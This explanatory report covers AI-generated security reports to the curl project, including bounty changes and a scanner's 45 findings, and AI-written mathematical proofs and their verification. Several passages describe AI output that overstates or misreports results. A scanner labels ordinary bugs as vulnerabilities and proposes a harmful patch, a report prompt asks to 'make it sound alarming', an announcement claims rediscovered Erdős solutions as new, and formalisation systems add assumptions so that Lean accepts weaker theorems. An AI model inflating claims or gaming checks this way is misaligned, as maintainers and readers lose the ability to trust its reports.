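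In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that the team received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025. Roughly 5% were genuine vulnerabilities and 20% were AI slop. The other three quarters were neither, so AI can't account for all of the decline, although he suspected that much of what he called "human slop" also came from a model.

Three or four of the team's seven members worked on each report, spending 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. With 5% of reports valid, the team dismissed 19 for every vulnerability it confirmed, spending between 28 and 228 hours on them. The true figure was probably nearer the bottom of that range, but some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could take up all of that time.

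The project added a question about AI use to the submission form, but reporters soon stopped answering it honestly. It also banned anyone who sent slop, and HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. Bans and lost reputation didn't deter people who could open a new account the following week. Brockmeier reports that public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

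The financial incentives worked against all of these. Suppose an AI-written report takes five minutes to produce and has a 1-in-100 chance of winning the lowest award, $500. It earns $5 on average, or $60 an hour, and the 99 failures carry no penalty except the occasional loss of an account. Because awards rose with severity, submitters also had a reason to exaggerate. Stenberg thought the $10,000 prize explained why reporters labelled everything critical. Purdy writes that one reporter left his prompt in the report, and that it ended with "and make it sound alarming".

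Curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Over almost seven years it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, by Stenberg's count, or about $1,150 each. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the prospect of a reward had tempted people to invent problems "in bad faith", which overloaded the team. Six months earlier, Stenberg had thought that many reporters sincerely believed they were helping and had been misled by AI companies' marketing. Both views can be true, since a bounty can attract both groups, but ending the payments would deter only the people acting in bad faith.

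### Why the fabrications stopped

curl also left HackerOne for GitHub's reporting system at the end of January, but the team regretted the move. GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports or label the slop, and it emailed the full text of each confidential report to the team. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying rewards, as Stenberg explained at the time.

In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15 or 16%, at least as high as in 2024, and many more of the remaining reports identified an ordinary bug. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In October, he wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that made-up reports had practically gone and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI to some extent.

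Better AI tools would explain both why the slop disappeared and why the number of accurate reports rose sharply. Ending the bounty could explain only the first. Maintainers from 27 other projects, including Python, Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, and not all of those projects had just cancelled a bounty. This was an informal poll on social media, so people with nothing to report probably didn't answer.

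Money probably mattered too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a surge of low-quality reports that spring at programs that still paid. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another large bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". It seems likely that better tools brought curl the good reports, while the lack of a reward kept some of the bad ones away. The two effects can't be separated using curl's figures, because the project dropped the money and changed platforms twice within five weeks, just as the models were improving.

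The team still occasionally receives a fabricated report. One came in August 2026 from a researcher who, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 14 August, seemed "to have been grossly misled by his AI". The team banned him, even though that description suggests an honest, if careless, mistake.

### More valid reports than the team can absorb

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through an eight-week release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, already a record for one release. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week on curl, was spending almost all his time on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

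A valid report takes more work than a false one. Stenberg sets out the steps in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team analyses the claim, questions the reporter and runs any code supplied. If the vulnerability is real, they agree on a severity with the reporter, write and test a fix, and work out which versions of curl are affected and which change introduced the fault. They describe all this in a security advisory and assign a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue. Then they warn the makers of Linux distributions about a week before the release. According to the October slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, better reports take longer, and the fix is usually quick.

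With AI, reporters now often supply a good reproducer, which used to be one of the hardest parts of their job. But the reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and several people running the same tools report the same flaw. Stenberg has seen no such surge in curl's ordinary bug reports or pull requests.

Stenberg can't ignore these reports, as people who dislike AI often advise him to, because some of them identify serious flaws. On September 15, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. If a user uploaded a file of about the right size to a malicious server, the server could interrupt the transfer so that curl kept using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own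 code on the user's machine. The curl team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical because several other conditions had to hold and a crash was much more likely, but it was still one of the worst in years. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its reproducer "awesome".

### A month with the door shut

By then the maintainers had already tried taking a break. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Ordinary issues and pull requests stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. He wrote that the maintainers would read about anyone else's emergencies in August.

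The maintainers felt the relief within days, according to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), also by Stenberg. They reviewed neglected pull requests, improved the documentation and took time off. One person emailed him a vulnerability report, which he ignored. Because curl issues its own CVE numbers, it was supposed to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but none came up. No company bought a support contract to get around the closure. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though few of them may have noticed.

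Stenberg had expected a flood of reports when the form reopened. He wrote in his weekly email of 8 August that the first came after 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability. Nobody knows whether attackers found something during July that a researcher would otherwise have reported, though Stenberg said that would surprise him.

The calm lasted a few weeks. The team had to pause its assessments again just before the 2 September release, and by October the key maintainers all felt overloaded. A closure gives people a rest, which may be reason enough to repeat it, but it doesn't reduce the rate at which reports arrive afterwards.

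### Reporting minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. They may use the private HackerOne form only if they think a vulnerability is high or critical, or are unsure of its severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the volume of reports was the only reason for the change. The team had quickly judged over 90% of recent submissions to be below high severity, so the rule makes nearly all of the work public.

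Anyone can now help curl judge whether a claim is a vulnerability, write the fix or look for related mistakes. Previously, researchers waited until after curl published a batch of fixes, then fed them to their AI tools and reported anything the team had missed. With a public process, they can do this before the release. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he expects more people to share it.

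Attackers can read the public reports too. curl used to publish fixes for minor vulnerabilities early without revealing their security implications until the release. Now an attacker may learn of those implications several weeks before the release. The maintainer accepts this because the flaws are minor. He dismisses the worry that someone will post a serious one by mistake, since it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. That seems right for people who want credit, but it is less certain for automated tools that assign severity themselves, and one misfiled report could do a lot of damage.

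The curl team also considered refusing all low-severity reports. But a reporter can appeal to the organisations that run the CVE catalogue, and if curl won't assign a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will. The maintainers can instead be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

### When is a bug a vulnerability?

A bug is behaviour that the developers didn't intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do harm they otherwise couldn't, such as reading another person's data. It can be hard to tell whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg describes several bugs, fixed in June 2026, in how curl handled web addresses that end in a dot. One let a website at `example.co.uk.` set a cookie, a small piece of stored data, for every site under `co.uk.`, and curl would later have sent it to those unrelated sites. The team gave that bug a CVE number. Another involved addresses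 ending in two dots, which caused errors in the part of curl that records which sites require an encrypted connection. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so they work only for someone who has set one up by hand. Stenberg mentions no CVE number for that bug, and it is hard to see how an attacker would have used it.

AI tools are good at finding cases like the double dot. They try combinations of curl's many options that no real program would use, and report whatever goes wrong. Some of these failures happen every time, so a developer whose program used such a combination would notice before releasing it. The bugs are real, but fixing them urgently would not protect any users.

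Reporting an ordinary bug as a vulnerability still creates extra work. curl's developers handle vulnerability reports before all other work, so several experienced people stop what they are doing. If they accept the label, they have to write an advisory and assign a number, and then everyone who ships curl has to decide whether to update. If they reject it, they have to show why the flaw is harmless, which can mean considering every way people use the software. A plain bug report about the same fault could wait until one developer had time.

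Mislabelling an ordinary bug as a security vulnerability is also a hidden flaw, and a reproducer doesn't reveal it. Running the code in the HTTP/3 report would have exposed the fraud, but a mislabelled bug is real, so its reproducer works and makes the security claim look more credible than it is.

Human reporters get this wrong too, as Stenberg points out, but they can't do it thousands of times in a day. The slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, which the company priced at $128,000. The half hour is an assumption, and the company has a commercial interest because it sells security tools, but even at three minutes per finding the assessment would cost 40 times as much as the scan.

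### Forty-five findings from one scan

The OSS Scanner gave curl a large test of how well AI draws this line. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October 2026, and on 5 November an automated email arrived that announced 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one as medium and 44 as low. Each came with its own report and a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how he posted them on GitHub over several days, to spare his colleagues, and what the team decided:

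| The team's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner was very good at finding bugs, since 41 of the 45 findings it reported as vulnerabilities pointed to something that needed fixing. But it was wrong about the security of 40 of them. The same email listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, so the scanner did distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities, but its threshold was far from the one curl's maintainers would have used.

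The team had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. That makes it harder to compare the scanner with other reporters. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl were ordinary bugs.

The single finding in the last row is the most alarming. The scanner presented curl's correct behaviour as a weakness and proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A tired maintainer who trusted the scanner's record and applied the patch would have made curl less safe while believing it was safer. The other patches were harmless, and a few were almost exactly what the team needed, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs had still not been dealt with.

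Other AI-assisted searches of curl have had a similar yield. Mythos, an Anthropic model, scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code in the spring and found one low-severity vulnerability. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week searching the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A week later the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

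Luna Tong's September report came from the same scanner as the 45 findings emailed in November, but it was far more useful, mostly because it concerned a much worse flaw. Tong had also put her name on the report and built a complete environment in which the team could watch the attack happen, whereas nobody seems to have assessed the November findings individually before sending them. Stenberg is glad of the bug fixes but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

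### What other programs require

HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told Purdy in May 2025 that the company supported researchers who used AI to improve their reports, but treated "hallucinated vulnerabilities" and vague or incorrect content as spam, subject to enforcement. Because this rule applies to a report's flaws however it was written, HackerOne doesn't need to detect AI use to enforce it. By March 2026 the platform was receiving 46,947 submissions a month, 76% more than a year before, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* That is a higher rate than curl has ever reported, so paying for reports doesn't inevitably overwhelm a program with bad ones.

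The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's reporters, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to support for fixing them. HackerOne, which administers the fund, said AI-assisted research had increased discoveries beyond projects' capacity to deal with them, as Slashdot reports in *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The fund's problem was the number of valid reports, whereas curl had stopped paying in January because too many reports were false.

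The decision forced Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, to suspend the rewards it had offered through the fund since 2016, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js also requires reporters to have a minimum Signal, a score that HackerOne calculates from the outcomes of a person's earlier reports. Slashdot reports that Google has stopped accepting AI-generated reports in the reward program for its open-source software.

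In *Raising the bar*, GitHub complains of a sharp increase in reports to its bounty that have no proof of concept or describe attacks that prove unworkable when examined. The Linux kernel's August documentation expects AI assistants to try to build a reproducer. Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's resident security developer, wrote in December 2024 that if a handful of projects he could see were getting AI-generated reports, the problem was probably widespread.

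curl's own advice to reporters asks for a reproducer and, if possible, a patch. It also asks them to open with a short paragraph in their own words about what the problem is and what harm it does. Stenberg calls this a reality check, because someone who can't write the paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

Each of these conditions catches a different kind of bad report:

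| Condition | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A working reproducer (curl, Linux kernel) | Invented crashes, if someone runs it | Real bugs labelled as vulnerabilities |
| A summary in the reporter's own words (curl) | Reporters who don't understand the finding | Summaries that a model wrote |
| A minimum reputation score (Node.js) | People with a record of bad reports | Mistakes by people with a good record |
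| No AI-generated reports (Google's open-source program) | Reports that are openly or obviously AI-written | Concealed AI use |
| A ban (curl) | The same account's next report | The same person's next account |

The reproducer was the most useful of these conditions in 2025, but it is somewhat less useful now that a model can produce one in a prompt or two. It is still the only condition that gives the team something to test. A reputation score has become more useful because it is based on maintainers' past verdicts, so it reflects whether someone habitually mistakes bugs for vulnerabilities. It also gives repeat offenders something to lose, which HackerOne's reputation penalty didn't do at curl, where a new account could report as freely as an old one. Google's rule would do curl the most harm if curl adopted it. Since all of its recent reports involved AI, curl would have to reject nearly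 everything, including the September flaw, or rely on reporters to hide their use of AI.

### The case for paying

The best argument for bounties is that they have been good value. The curl project paid an average of $1,150 for each of its 87 vulnerabilities, which is cheap for software that runs almost everywhere, even counting the hours the team spent on false reports. When Stenberg first considered dropping the rewards, he expected to lose some highly skilled professional researchers. A bounty may be the only pay available to someone who works alone.

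Researchers who use AI can be among a bug bounty program's best contributors. Engineers at the security company Aisle have spent about a year searching curl's code with AI tools, and their work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. They have also contributed several dozen changes to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences" and credits the skilled people behind the tools' findings. If curl had refused AI-generated reports, or treated them all with suspicion, it could have driven Aisle away.

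Aisle's record is a good argument for welcoming AI-assisted work, but a weaker one for paying for it. Aisle says that 18 vulnerabilities it found were published with the curl release of 14 October 2026, more than eight months after the bounty ended. Anthropic also reported the September flaw without a reward. Finding a flaw in curl is good publicity for such companies. An equally important but little-known library can't offer them that publicity, and may still need to pay someone to look for flaws.

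Some companies are keeping their programs. Sophos, a security company, argues in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that a bounty program now also tests whether an organisation can assess and fix flaws as fast as outsiders find them. That makes sense for a business with staff to assign, but a team of volunteers already knows it can't keep up.

If rewards return to open source, they will probably have to work differently. In 2025 a security researcher suggested to Stenberg that submitters pay a deposit, refunded only if their report is valid. In the earlier illustration, a careless report earned $5 on average. With a $10 deposit, it would lose $4.90 on average. Someone who is right half the time would lose an average of $5 in deposits per report but win an average of at least $250, so the deposit would hardly deter them. But a deposit excludes people who can't afford it or have no way to send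 money, and Stenberg thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system to handle the payments.

The other option is to pay for the work that is now scarce. The Internet Bug Bounty spent four fifths of its payouts on discovery when finding flaws was the hard part. curl is short of people who can assess reports and prepare advisories, and rewarding people for submitting more reports adds to their work. Stenberg would rather companies that depend on curl bought support contracts, so that the project could employ more developers.

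## What happened when AI-written proofs turned out to be wrong?

A mathematician has to read a written proof to check it, whereas a security team can run a reproducer. One early error can invalidate the rest of the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once and withdrew three within a day.

### One wrong sign

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI warned that some results without a computer-checked proof could have issues, and promised to fix these quickly and keep every earlier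 version public.

On 7 October OpenAI announced that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. One of the three withdrawn papers was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving Weil classes on abelian eightfolds. The conjecture predicts that certain features of high-dimensional shapes come from simpler shapes defined by polynomial equations.

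The faulty argument used a theorem that applies only if a certain count comes to zero. The manuscript sets out a convention for which terms in the count are positive and which are negative. The model used +1 where the convention gave −1, which made the terms cancel and the theorem seem to apply. With the correct sign, the count isn't zero, so the theorem can't be used and the rest of the argument is unsupported.

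Here is an invented example of the same mistake. A walker leaves home and takes one step east, then three west. Steps east count as +1 and steps west as −1. Someone who enters the third step as +1 gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 and concludes that the walker is back home. The correct total is −2, so the walker is two steps west of home, and any plan that depends on the walker being home fails, however carefully the rest of it is worked out. A reader who checked only the sum would find nothing wrong with it. To find the mistake, they would have to compare each sign with the direction of the step.

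The two dependent papers may have contained no mistakes of their own, but they relied on a construction that didn't work. A sound program can fail in the same way because of a bug in a library it uses.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and fixed an outdated citation, so not all 14 papers had errors of logic. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or an outside reader found the sign error. There seem to have been no further withdrawals by November, when Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still mentioned only the original three and the 14 revisions.

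OpenAI did much of what open-source maintainers ask of submitters. It disclosed that AI had written the papers, warned readers about possible errors and explained the errors it acknowledged. But by Liu's account, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and OpenAI credited them to itself without naming a human author. Other mathematicians therefore did much of the checking, and one association complained that mathematicians had never asked for the work.

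### A reported error that wasn't there

People who check proofs also make mistakes. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results. According to its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal version of each argument in Lean. Two researchers, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, audited the proof about quantum games and reported that a condition in one of its lemmas, or intermediate results, was reversed. They later withdrew the objection.

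In these games, two players answer a referee's questions. They can't communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles. The theorem is about how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. The lemma involves choosing rounds one at a time. A standard argument of this kind keeps adding rounds as long as players who have won all the rounds chosen so far would still have more than, say, a 10% chance of losing another. Each added round then cuts their chance of winning all the chosen rounds by more than a tenth, so after 20 rounds that chance is below 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

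The manuscript's symbol for losing round *i* is the symbol for winning it with a bar on top. When software extracted the text from the PDF, it dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to require a more than 10% chance of *winning* the next round. Players who never lose would satisfy that condition, and their chance of a perfect record wouldn't fall at all. The objection was therefore sensible, but it applied to the altered formula, not OpenAI's.

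Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) revised *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* on 25 August, after inspecting the typeset manuscript, and recorded no confirmed defect in the argument they had examined. They describe their earlier mistake openly and say that any account still listing the supposed error is out of date.

The Sienickis' wider audit drew on 18 assessments covering all ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main theorem. However, the assessments varied in depth, and the Sienickis had contributed to some of them. One reviewer wanted major revisions to the eighth proof, which concerns the volume of certain geometric shapes, because several steps were too compressed to check. That reviewer did not find an error, but did not verify the proof either. The seventh result has better support because another researcher has since published a stronger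 theorem. If that theorem is correct and the definitions match, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems mathematicians had taken from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI initially thought one of its attempts was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after experts and other readers criticized it. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the ten solutions correct.

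### Correct answers that weren't new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. These are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and a website tracks which ones have been solved. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, reports that the answers were already online and that Weil's post has since been deleted.

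Weil had also claimed progress on eleven more problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that he marked a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution, even though one might already exist. OpenAI researchers then acknowledged that the model had found existing papers and had not produced new proofs.

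The flaw here was in who got credit, and the published solutions could still be correct. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, and the announcement would have been accurate if it had claimed only that. Checking a proof line by line doesn't reveal this kind of flaw, so someone has to search the literature, where the same problem may appear under another name.

A formal proof doesn't show whether a problem had already been solved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalised them in Lean. Liu notes that one of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

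Questions of credit are harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. According to Liu, after OpenAI's August release, researchers in the field raised the possibility that some key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. A literature search can't confirm or rule that out, because doing so would take evidence of what the model was trained on or given.

### What does a formal proof guarantee?

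To write a formal proof, someone states the theorem, its definitions and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A complete formal version of the faulty argument would have exposed the sign error, because the program would not accept +1 where the definitions give −1.

Constantin reports that many, but not all, of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October collection had formal proofs. That fits Liu's estimate that about half were unverified at release. The three withdrawn papers presumably had no formal proofs of their main theorems, because OpenAI could have rewritten a paper around a valid formal proof instead of withdrawing it.

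Lean checks the formal statement it receives, which may not be what the paper claims. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might try to state it in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
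```

The first two lines are meant to state that, however large a number *n* you choose, there is a bigger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. But the arrow means "if … then", so the theorem actually states that there is some *p* such that, *if* *p* is bigger than *n*, then both numbers are prime. The last line proves this by choosing *p* = 0. Zero is never bigger than *n*, so the "if" part is false and neither number needs to be prime. The proof is valid but shows nothing about twin primes. If the arrow were replaced with the "and" symbol (∧), the statement would express the real conjecture and this proof would fail.

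A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but a person still has to decide whether it is the right statement. The curl project had the same difficulty with reproducers, which couldn't show whether a bug was a vulnerability.

Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalised 50 theorems by hand and reviewed them. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. Contributors to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had made 511 such corrections by October 2026, though some may have been to the same statement.

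Systems that translate whole papers into Lean have the same problem. In the *Paper2Lean* (2026) evaluation, four experts each compared the Lean statements for five papers with the originals. They found 21 discrepancies, all in Lean code that compiled without any gaps in the proofs. A system that has trouble proving a theorem can add an assumption that makes the proof easier, and Lean will accept the weaker theorem.

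*LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that one manuscript in OpenAI's October collection requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from pieces such as triangles, while its Lean version omits that requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch in its documentation. How much such an omission matters depends on the theorem. If the paper claims that every two-dimensional complex has some property, the omission does no harm, because a proof for complexes of any dimension also covers the two-dimensional ones. It does matter if the paper claims that a two-dimensional example exists, because the Lean proof could use an example of some other dimension.

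A written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the incorrect factorization gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the written version was sound.

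The researchers found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its main theorem is that solutions can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the manuscript bounds a function's derivatives, or rates of change, using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs five, so it is slightly weaker, and it is proved by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof can establish the main theorem without verifying this lemma as written, which matters because another mathematician might want to use the lemma. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

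Checking a formal statement is still much less work than checking a whole proof. The November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, but people only need to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on to see what it proves. *LeanReviewBench* describes a Brownian motion project whose main theorem depended on 227 other items. A software tool selected 14 of these for people to check.

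Formalising an argument can also reveal mistakes that human authors and referees missed. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an AI-assisted formalisation of a published proof in quantum computing showed that one parameter had to be at least 400 times larger than the printed condition required. The theorem's conclusion still held after the researchers corrected this and several other problems.

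### How many errors are left?

The three withdrawn papers make up 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4% with the 14 revised ones. These percentages include only papers with acknowledged problems, most of which came to light within days, and leave out any with errors that haven't been found.

Closer checking of a few papers gives a much higher figure. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify checked 11 preprints from OpenAI, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area, and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes.

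Those 11 papers weren't a random sample of the 722. Papers on central problems may be longer and harder than most, and the developers had an interest in showing that their tool worked. If the sample had been random, one could say with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contained a mistake, because 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. Even with these caveats, it would be surprising if only 17 of the 722 papers had anything wrong with them.

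Many mistakes can be repaired. OpenAI withdrew only three of the 17 papers with acknowledged problems and revised the rest. Published human work contains repairable mistakes too. In 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers, the AI models found a missing assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing. The error rates of the two sets of papers can't be compared, because the *Annals* audit checked the statements of theorems while OSVerify reviewed whole papers.

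Another reason for caution is that OpenAI tried so many problems that even a very reliable check could let through quite a few wrong proofs. For example, if the model truly solved 336 of the 4,000 and produced wrong proofs for the other 3,664, a check that caught 99% of the wrong proofs would still miss about 37, and about one in ten of the published results would be false. The accuracy of OpenAI's checks isn't known. This concern largely doesn't apply to results with faithful formal proofs.

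A clean review from an AI doesn't prove that a paper is correct either. Liu describes a number theory paper that models from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one while running on an older OpenAI model than the earlier review had used. Until someone has formalised a result or worked through it in detail, a mathematician who builds on it risks relying on an error, as happened in the two papers that depended on the wrong sign.

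## What rules have mathematicians set for AI-written work?

By long-standing custom, mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for everything in it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes this custom and adds that a person can now prompt an AI system for a proof without being able to understand it, verify it or take responsibility for it. The paper is by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies. No single body makes rules for mathematicians, so archives, software libraries and conferences have each had to decide what to ask of people who use AI in this way.

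### Signing for a paper

Many mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, an online archive, before a journal reviews them. arXiv allows them to use AI, but in May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for using it carelessly. In his post, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, he wrote that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Analytics Insight. A moderator must flag the problem and a section chair must confirm it, and the authors can appeal.

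The evidence has to be blatant. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of references to papers that don't exist and a leftover AI-generated note to the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich reasons that after finding something like this, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That seems fair, but a paper with genuine references and a wrong sign in its main calculation would show no such evidence. The high threshold does protect authors who checked their work and still got it wrong. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

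### Proofs that a computer has already checked

Lean rejects invalid proofs, so reviewers for Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, spend their time on whether the definitions are right and whether the library should include the material. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* warns that maintainers may turn down code that would be hard to maintain as Lean and the library change, and that they will face harder choices as open pull requests pile up. It encourages contributors to find their own reviewers, who needn't be maintainers. These conditions apply whoever wrote the code, but they matter more when an AI system can produce a valid proof faster than reviewers can decide whether the library needs it.

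Paris (2026) handled this considerately in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, a post to Mathlib's forum about roughly 28,800 lines of Lean that a swarm of AI agents had written under his direction. He named the model, listed the parts that might interest the community and made no claim that they met Mathlib's standards, leaving reviewers free to take only what they wanted.

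Lean users also discuss how to record AI use. In a January thread on the community's chat service, Lean Zulip (2026), one contributor recommended naming AI tools as co-authors of commits and noted that Mathlib had done this for Aristotle. RustPython's maintainers reject that kind of credit. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich raised a harder case. He had used Claude to look up theorem names and syntax, then pasted in the useful parts of its replies, and he asked whether the result was "AI-generated" or still his.

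The record of work on the Erdős problems has to show what AI contributed, as well as whether it took part. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, and other mathematicians keep a list of AI contributions. The list is useful only if it separates new proofs from rediscovered ones, such as the solution to number 397. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists problems 146, 180 and 183 among those that AI has resolved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems site, corrected OpenAI's claims in 2025, but in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he credits AI with helping mathematicians "to more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics".

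### Explaining the proof on camera

The most ambitious new rules come from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee of 99 researchers calls the rules experiments. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. It worried about too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

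Everyone may use AI, including reviewers. Under the call for papers from STOC, authors must disclose substantive use but not copy-editing, and every listed author must be human. The committee suggests that all papers include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if it only states that the authors used none. Disclosure is a minor part of the scheme, though. The other rules would work much the same if nobody disclosed anything:

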